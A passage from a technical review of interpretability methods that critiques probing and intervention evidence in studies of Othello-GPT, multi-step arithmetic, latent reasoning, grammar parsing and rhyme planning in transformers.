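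Probes recovered w from most of the larger networks but not from many of the smaller ones. Kantamneni and colleagues then fitted *reverse probes*, which predict the hidden state from w and w². A reverse probe's R² is the share of the state's variance that its inputs explain. They treat a high R² as weak causal evidence, because a network is unlikely to devote its state to something it doesn't use. The toy network that stores x² but outputs u is a counterexample. x² accounts for 2 of the 4 units of variance in its state but has no effect on the output.

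The stronger test used the reverse probes to write the state expected for w = 0.5 into the network. If the network uses that state, it should continue every sequence with a slope of 0.5.

| Result | Networks |
|---|---|
| The slope became 0.5 | 4 |
| Partial success | 3 |
| Partial success, with slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 |
| Failure | 16 |

The two networks in the third row appear to store w², which has the same value for both slopes. The four successes are good evidence that those networks use what the probe reads. The failures are harder to interpret because some of the networks had no readable w, and others may have kept the original slope in a state that the intervention did not change.

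Kantamneni and colleagues then moved to a physical system, a mass on a spring without friction. The transformers receive its position and velocity at regular intervals and predict the next pair. One exact method multiplies the current pair by a matrix:

(xₙ₊₁, vₙ₊₁) = e^(AΔt) (xₙ, vₙ)

Here A is a matrix that depends on the spring's frequency, and Δt is the time between observations. Two approximate methods use AΔt or its powers instead. For each method, Kantamneni and colleagues used a reverse probe to predict a hidden state from the method's matrix, replaced the real hidden state with the prediction, and counted how many networks still did better than always predicting the average.

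| Quantity | Best probe R² | Best reverse probe R² | Networks that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AΔt | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 |
| (AΔt)³ | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 |
| e^(AΔt) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 |

All three quantities depend on the same frequency and time step, so probes can partly read the other two from a network that computes one. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial states from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes and reverse probes for the other two quantities scored about as well on these states as on the real networks. They also generated states with a changed Δt, and the networks' predictions followed the new value best when the states came from e^(AΔt).

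The paper concludes that the transformers probably use the exact method, perhaps along with others. Changing Δt is a more demanding test of this than beating a constant guess, which is easy to do. The evidence is much weaker for springs with friction, where e^(AΔt) explained at most 16% of the variance of any state.

### Finding the weights that compute a variable

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for the weights responsible for a variable, rather than changing the network's states. Their method, *circuit probing*, freezes the network and trains a mask that switches off some of the neurons in one attention or feedforward block. The neurons left on form the circuit. Training makes the block's outputs similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and different for inputs that don't, and it penalises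 large circuits. A simple classifier is then given one example output per value and labels each new output by the nearest example. If it succeeds, the researcher removes the circuit from the full network and measures how much performance drops.

In one experiment, a transformer computed a² + b modulo 113, which doesn't require b², but linear and nonlinear probes still read b² modulo 113 with 100% accuracy. The input baseline would also succeed, because b is a single token. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, where chance is 50%.

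Erasing b² with LEACE lowered the network's accuracy, which wrongly suggested that the network uses b². There are 57 different squares modulo 113, and erasing the directions that separate them also destroys most of the information about which of the 113 numbers b is. The network needs b, so a drop in accuracy after an erasure doesn't show that the network uses the particular property erased. Circuit probing can mislead in the same way, since removing the supposed circuit for b² also ruined the network's performance. The removal is informative only if the classifier has first succeeded.

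Lepori and colleagues also trained one network on two tasks. Both needed a modulo 29, but only the first needed b modulo 31 and only the second needed c modulo 23. Nonlinear probes could read even the variable that the current task didn't need, while linear probes and circuit probing mostly could not. The methods differed further when Lepori and colleagues removed each variable and measured accuracy on both tasks:

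| Variable removed | Circuit removed: task 1, task 2 | Erasure from states: task 1, task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a modulo 29 (both tasks) | 3.7%, 3.7% | 3.6%, 3.3% |
| b modulo 31 (task 1) | 3.2%, 28.1% | 2.2%, 2.9% |
| c modulo 23 (task 2) | 48%, 4.8% | 3.7%, 4.5% |

Removing a circuit hurt the task that needed it most, but also damaged the other. Erasing a variable from the states always ruined both tasks, so erasure could not be used to distinguish the shared variable from the others.

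The method worked less consistently on language models. In GPT-2 Small, removing a circuit from the attention block of layer 6 made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing the same number of other neurons did not. In GPT-2 Medium, Lepori and colleagues found no circuit for this choice.

### States the network never visits

Copies can hide a real use. Interventions can also create the appearance of a use that never occurs in normal operation, by pushing the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example. A state (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units, where r again replaces negative numbers with zero:

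Unit 1: r(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

Unit 2: r(h₂ − 0.5)

Unit 3: r(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive, and "B" otherwise. Natural inputs produce two states of each class. A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B states:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
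| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention changes both answers to "A", but the first answer changes only because of unit 3, which no natural input activates. Counting changed answers would therefore overstate the intervention's success.

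Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between natural A states. For the first B state, this is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network answers "B" again. They take this as confirmation that the original effect was artificial. But the network gives this answer at a point exactly halfway between the two A states. A point between natural states may be unnatural, so this safeguard could also hide a real effect. Their other suggestion, to check whether the intervention activates units that natural inputs leave inactive, is more direct.

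Interventions often produce states unlike those that occur naturally in the network. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can produce a point at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used interventions on language models produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but an intervention that seems harmless in one context may change the output in another. They therefore recommend reporting how far the states have moved and testing each intervention in several contexts.

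Removing a direction can also give the later layers values they have never received. For example, if the component along w is always between 5 and 7, the removal formula sets it to 0. Setting it to its average instead avoids this particular problem.

### When a probe is enough

Testing whether the network computed something does not require an intervention. If a linear probe clearly beats the input baseline, the network has performed a nonlinear step, whether or not later layers use the result. Showing that training produced that step requires a comparison with randomised networks.

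An intervention could give the wrong answer about whether the network computed a value. The sine networks computed the sin(10xₙ) that remains after layer 2, but changing it there cannot affect the output. At p = 0.01, changing the sine after layer 1 would usually make no difference either, because later positions rarely use it. Conversely, changing xₙ at layer 0 alters the output whenever the switch at position n is off, even though xₙ is an input, which the network did not compute.

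Ravichander and colleagues also consider probes useful when someone plans to use a network's states for another purpose. In that case, the states need to contain the relevant information, but the original network need not have used it.

Wu and colleagues' claim about pre-caching does concern use, however, and changing the stored sine after layer 1 would test it directly.

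## What have probes found in models that play, calculate and plan?

The best-known search for a hidden computation in a transformer involves the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move changes the colour of any opposing discs caught in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square of one move, and the network predicts the next. Its input never includes the board, yet its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time.

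### The Othello board

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues probed the states after every layer for the contents of each square: black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. The probes had these error rates, from the best layer to the worst:

| Probe | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
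| One hidden layer | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |

Part of this target is linear in the inputs. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so a weighted sum of the moves shows which squares are empty. The colours are harder because later moves can flip them. A probe that knew only which squares were empty and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The linear probes on the trained network therefore recover only a little more than which squares are empty.

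Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe itself may have computed the board. The probe's extra hidden layer barely helped on the randomised network, which is some evidence against this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and q be 1 when it is black's turn. Then

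yours = c XOR q

and, equally, c = yours XOR q. If the network stores "yours" and q along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. Linear probes for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black, white or empty.

The labels matter only because each probe covered both players' turns. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" label the same pieces, so a linear probe for colour would have succeeded there too.

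Two entries in Nanda and colleagues' results can't be right as labelled. They report 90.9% accuracy at layer 0 for classifying squares as mine, yours or empty. A probe that identifies a square's contents also identifies whether it is empty, and before the first attention step their probe for emptiness was right only 76.8% of the time. The row probably starts after layer 1. They also report 34–37% for a randomised network, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it isn't a useful baseline.

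*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supplies the missing input baseline, called the *floor*. This is the accuracy that a set of trained predictors can reach from simple features of the moves, such as who placed each disc, without simulating any flips. Perfect accuracy is possible in principle because the moves determine the board. The "share recovered" in the table is the gain defined earlier, with accuracy in place of R².

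| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | about 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colour therefore gives no evidence that the network computed anything, but the linear probe for mine and yours shows that it computed most of the flips. The 0.45 is specific to Garg's nonlinear probe, and the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reached would give about 0.92. A more detailed description of the moves might raise the floor, since a disc with many later moves around it is more likely to have changed colour.

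Interventions show that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one square in that representation by adding a probe direction to the network's internal state at each layer. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, based on the nonlinear probe, gave an average of 0.12.

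The network probably uses more than the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, the complete list of legal moves can often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

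Later studies have tested how general the result is. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that a linear representation of the board appears even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the original probing evidence and retests the hypothesis with other methods on seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5.

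### Arithmetic written out in steps

Multi-step arithmetic also gives every intermediate result a known value. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine language models problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models wrote out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*, or CoT) before answering. Kudo and colleagues asked whether the models had already computed the answer while reading the problem.

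They fitted a separate linear classifier for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No expression, such as 2 + 3, occurred in both sets. The table gives the best accuracy at any position and layer for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after it starts to write:

| Problem | Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 100% | 100% |
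| | A | 36% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 51% | 100% |
| | A | 18% | over 97% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 48% | 100% |
| | C (not needed) | 44% | 24% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 51% | 100% |
| | A | 18% | 100% |

For the second problem, the probes' best accuracy for A before writing was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models. This is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit, in which case those probes found nothing.

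The near-perfect scores after writing starts are less informative than they look, because the output layer is linear and a linear probe can therefore read the right digit whenever the model is about to write it. In the second problem, for example, accuracy for B first passes 90% at token 16 of the reasoning, one token before the model writes B's value. The evidence that the models calculate late comes from the low scores before writing, but low scores alone can't rule out a value stored in a nonlinear form.

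An input baseline would help to interpret the scores near 50%. If every problem were an addition, B would be the sum of two digits, and a linear classifier could read it from copies of them. The problems also contain subtractions, which makes the target harder. Consider four expressions:

3 + 2 = 5, 9 − 4 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7, 9 − 2 = 7

Together, the first two contain the same first digits, signs and second digits as the last two. As with the four men in the earlier example, no linear classifier can get all four right, so copies of the tokens are not enough for perfect accuracy. Those copies might well be enough for 50% accuracy, but Kudo and colleagues don't report that baseline.

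Before the models start writing, probes read the unneeded variable C almost as accurately as B, which suggests that the models may only have gathered the digits. Probe accuracy for C is low afterwards, which Kudo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model avoids unnecessary work. But the written reasoning never repeats C's equation, so C's digits are also harder for probes to read there.

To calculate A, a model that relies on variable names has to find the equation that defines B. Its attention has to match the letters and then retrieve a value, so the result depends on products of names and digits. But all problems of one type share a format, so B's definition is always in the same place, and a model could learn that position from the three worked examples in its prompt. The shared format also means that, for the probe, A is a fixed function of three digits and two signs. Shuffling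 the equations would make A depend on the names and weaken any baseline built from digits at fixed positions.

The interventions give more direct evidence of late calculation than the probes do. Kudo and colleagues copied states from a run on a different problem into Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced the states at the equation B = 2 + 3 in the written reasoning, the model then wrote a different value for B. Replacing the states at the same equation in the question had almost no effect, although probes could partly read B there. Some other model families showed a weak effect.

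Qwen2.5-7B can do some of this arithmetic without writing it out. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 78% of the second type of problem, and the best probe accuracy for B before the answer was 69% instead of 51%. So the model may calculate late because it can write out its steps, as much as because of any limit on what it can do while reading.

### Reasoning steps without words

Some models replace written reasoning with a series of hidden vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, in which a model feeds six of its own vectors back into itself before answering. It learns to do this partly by imitating a version of itself that writes its steps. Their main network has three layers and receives numbers x₁, x₂, … from 1 to 49. It starts from s₁ = x₁ and has to compute

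sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (modulo 50)

With three inputs, the answer is s₃ and the intermediate result is s₂. Liang and Pan fitted linear classifiers with 50 categories at every input, the marker that starts the hidden reasoning, the six hidden steps, and two markers before the answer. They probed each position before layer 1 and after each of the three layers, using only problems the network solved.

The value of s₂ becomes readable after layer 2 at the starting marker and stays so, with nearly perfect accuracy, through all six steps. Chance accuracy of 2% is far too low a baseline, because a linear classifier built from parity and powers of 2 could be right at least 57% of the time given only copies of x₁ and x₂. Modulo 25, every number that isn't a multiple of 5 is a power of 2, so multiplying two such numbers adds their exponents. A linear classifier can read much of that sum.

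It can't be right much more often than that. Modulo 50,

1 · 3 = 3, 49 · 47 = 3, 1 · 47 = 47, 49 · 3 = 47

This is the same conflict as with the plus and minus signs, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four right. Every pair of inputs belongs to such a group of four unless its product is a multiple of 25, so the classifier can get at most 77% right overall. The nearly perfect scores are well above this limit, so the network must have combined the two numbers nonlinearly.

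The probes before layer 1 can't serve as an input baseline for the hidden steps, because the input vector at each of these steps is an earlier output of the network and may already contain s₂.

Liang and Pan also tested whether the network uses s₂. In one test, they swapped in a state from a problem with a different s₂ but the same x₃. In another, they let the answer position attend to only the starting marker, only the hidden steps, or only the end marker.

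| Position | Answer switches to the other problem's after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

Probes read s₂ almost equally well at all these positions, but the positions play different roles in the computation. A swap at the starting marker also changes the steps that follow, because the network computes them from the marker. A swap at step 5 leaves the earlier copies of s₂ intact, so the answer position can read those instead.

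With four or more multiplications, probes could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results. With a prime modulus such as 41, they couldn't read even the last one, and the network's accuracy dropped sharply. Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each multiplication discards. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 reduces 50 possible values to 5, so the network can often ignore much earlier inputs. Modulo a prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all values distinct, so the result still depends on every earlier input.

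### The structure of a sentence

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026), the hidden quantities are the symbols of an artificial grammar. A top symbol expands into two or three others, each of those expands again, and a third round of expansion produces the tokens of the sentence. There are eight symbols at each level, and the expansion rules are random. The transformer receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

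The *inside-outside algorithm* gives the best possible prediction. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens, calculating how likely each symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass works downwards, using the surrounding context to adjust these probabilities.

Parley probed networks of 6 and 12 layers for three hidden symbols, at every layer from the embedding upwards. The test sentences had 27 tokens, because every symbol expanded into three. Parley placed each probe at the last token that the symbol covers:

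| Tokens covered | Position probed | Possible strings of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | 24 | 128 |
| 19–21 | 21 | 128 |
| 1–9 | 9 | 524,288 |

The symbols became readable in this order during training, each as the network's loss fell to a new plateau. Parley's formulas give plateaus of about 1.21, 0.69, 0.35 and 0.26 nats. At the first plateau, the network can't determine whether the last token completes a group of two or of three. Once it recognises tokens 22–24 as a complete group of three, it can infer that the next three tokens also form a group, and the loss falls to 0.69.

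Parley reports no input baseline, which would be low but not zero for the two smaller symbols. A linear fit to three tokens has 21 free weights besides the constant, so with random rules it would explain about 21/127, or 17%, of the variance in whether a given symbol is present.

Memorising is a more serious concern for these two symbols. Each of the 128 strings appeared about 256 times in the 32,768 training sentences. If the state had a separate direction for each string, a probe could memorise which symbol goes with which string. For the symbol that covers nine tokens, the training sentences include at most 6% of the possible strings, so a probe that only memorised strings would fail on most of the test set.

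The scores rise over four checkpoints from the same training run, which counts against accidental readability.

Parley also probed position 26 for the last token. In the deeper networks, probes could read the symbol covering nine tokens by about the middle layer, while the prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the network. This order fits an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Without interventions, though, we can't rule out that the later layers use something that merely correlates with the symbols.

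### Looking ahead to a rhyme

A probe for the last token of Parley's sentences predicts what the network is about to output. Some researchers probe for tokens further ahead to look for plans. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, began with ordinary text. They had three large models continue 1,200 passages and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens no probe at any layer of any model did better than guessing from overall word frequencies.

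Ma and Rui then studied rhyming couplets, where the first line restricts how the second can end. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyme word and tested them on 200 others. They probed the last word of the first line, the line break after it, and the first tokens of the second line.

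Probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word, about eight tokens later, far better than probes on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead. In the largest models, the line-break probes also did better than probes at the first token of the second line. For Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

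A probe can predict a future token even if the model did not prepare for it. In the sine task with the switch always on, the correct outputs at positions n and n + 1 are both sums of ten sines, nine of which they share. Their correlation is 0.9, so a probe could predict the next output with an R² of 0.81 from a state at position n that held only the current output. Evidence of pre-caching can come only from the one sine in the next output that the current output does not contain.

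Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". If attention copies that word to the line break, a linear probe there can predict "night" by learning that the two words are often paired, even if the model hasn't chosen "night" yet. Any function of a single token is linear in its one-hot code, so the natural baseline is a linear classifier on the first rhyme word alone. Ma and Rui don't report this baseline, though they acknowledge that attention might carry the word along without the model using it later.

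The comparison with ordinary text doesn't replace this baseline, because words that end couplets come from a narrower range than words in general and are easier to guess. Comparing positions within the same couplets is fairer, since the words to predict are the same, but it doesn't distinguish a copied word from a plan.

Interventions gave very different results for models with similar probe scores. Ma and Rui replaced the state at one position with a state from a couplet with another rhyme, such as "fear" for "fright", and counted how often the second line then followed the new rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each. With all layers replaced at once, the largest model in each family gave these results:

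| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information that the probes read at the line break. The other two models kept attending to the rhyme word itself. In Gemma, the information moved to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Replacing the outputs of feedforward blocks had no effect.

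So Gemma stores information at the line break for later use, but attention moved that information there from the rhyme word. The test measured which rhyme the line followed, not which word the model had selected in advance. Gemma may store only the sound to match and select the word later.

### Which checks the studies ran

In the table, "passed" means the result supports the claim that the network computed or used the target. None of the studies reports a control task with random labels.

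| Study and target | Input baseline | Untrained or less trained network | Separation of test data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: black/white, linear | Failed, according to Garg | Passed by a small margin | Random split of states | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues: black/white, nonlinear | Passed, according to Garg | Passed | Random split of states | Passed |
| Nanda and colleagues: mine/yours | Passed, according to Garg | Reported, but unreliable | Separate games | Passed |
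| Kudo and colleagues: values of variables | Not reported | Not reported | No shared expressions | Passed for the written reasoning, mostly failed for the question |
| Liang and Pan: s₂ | Not reported, but scores exceed the 77% limit | Not reported | Random split of problems | Passed for early steps, failed for late ones |
| Parley: grammar symbols | Not reported | Passed, using earlier checkpoints | Separate sentences | Not reported |
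| Ma and Rui: token eight places ahead | Failed against word frequencies | Not reported | Separate passages | Not reported |
| Ma and Rui: rhyme word, at the line break | Not reported | Not reported | Separate couplets | Passed for Gemma-3-27B, failed for the others |
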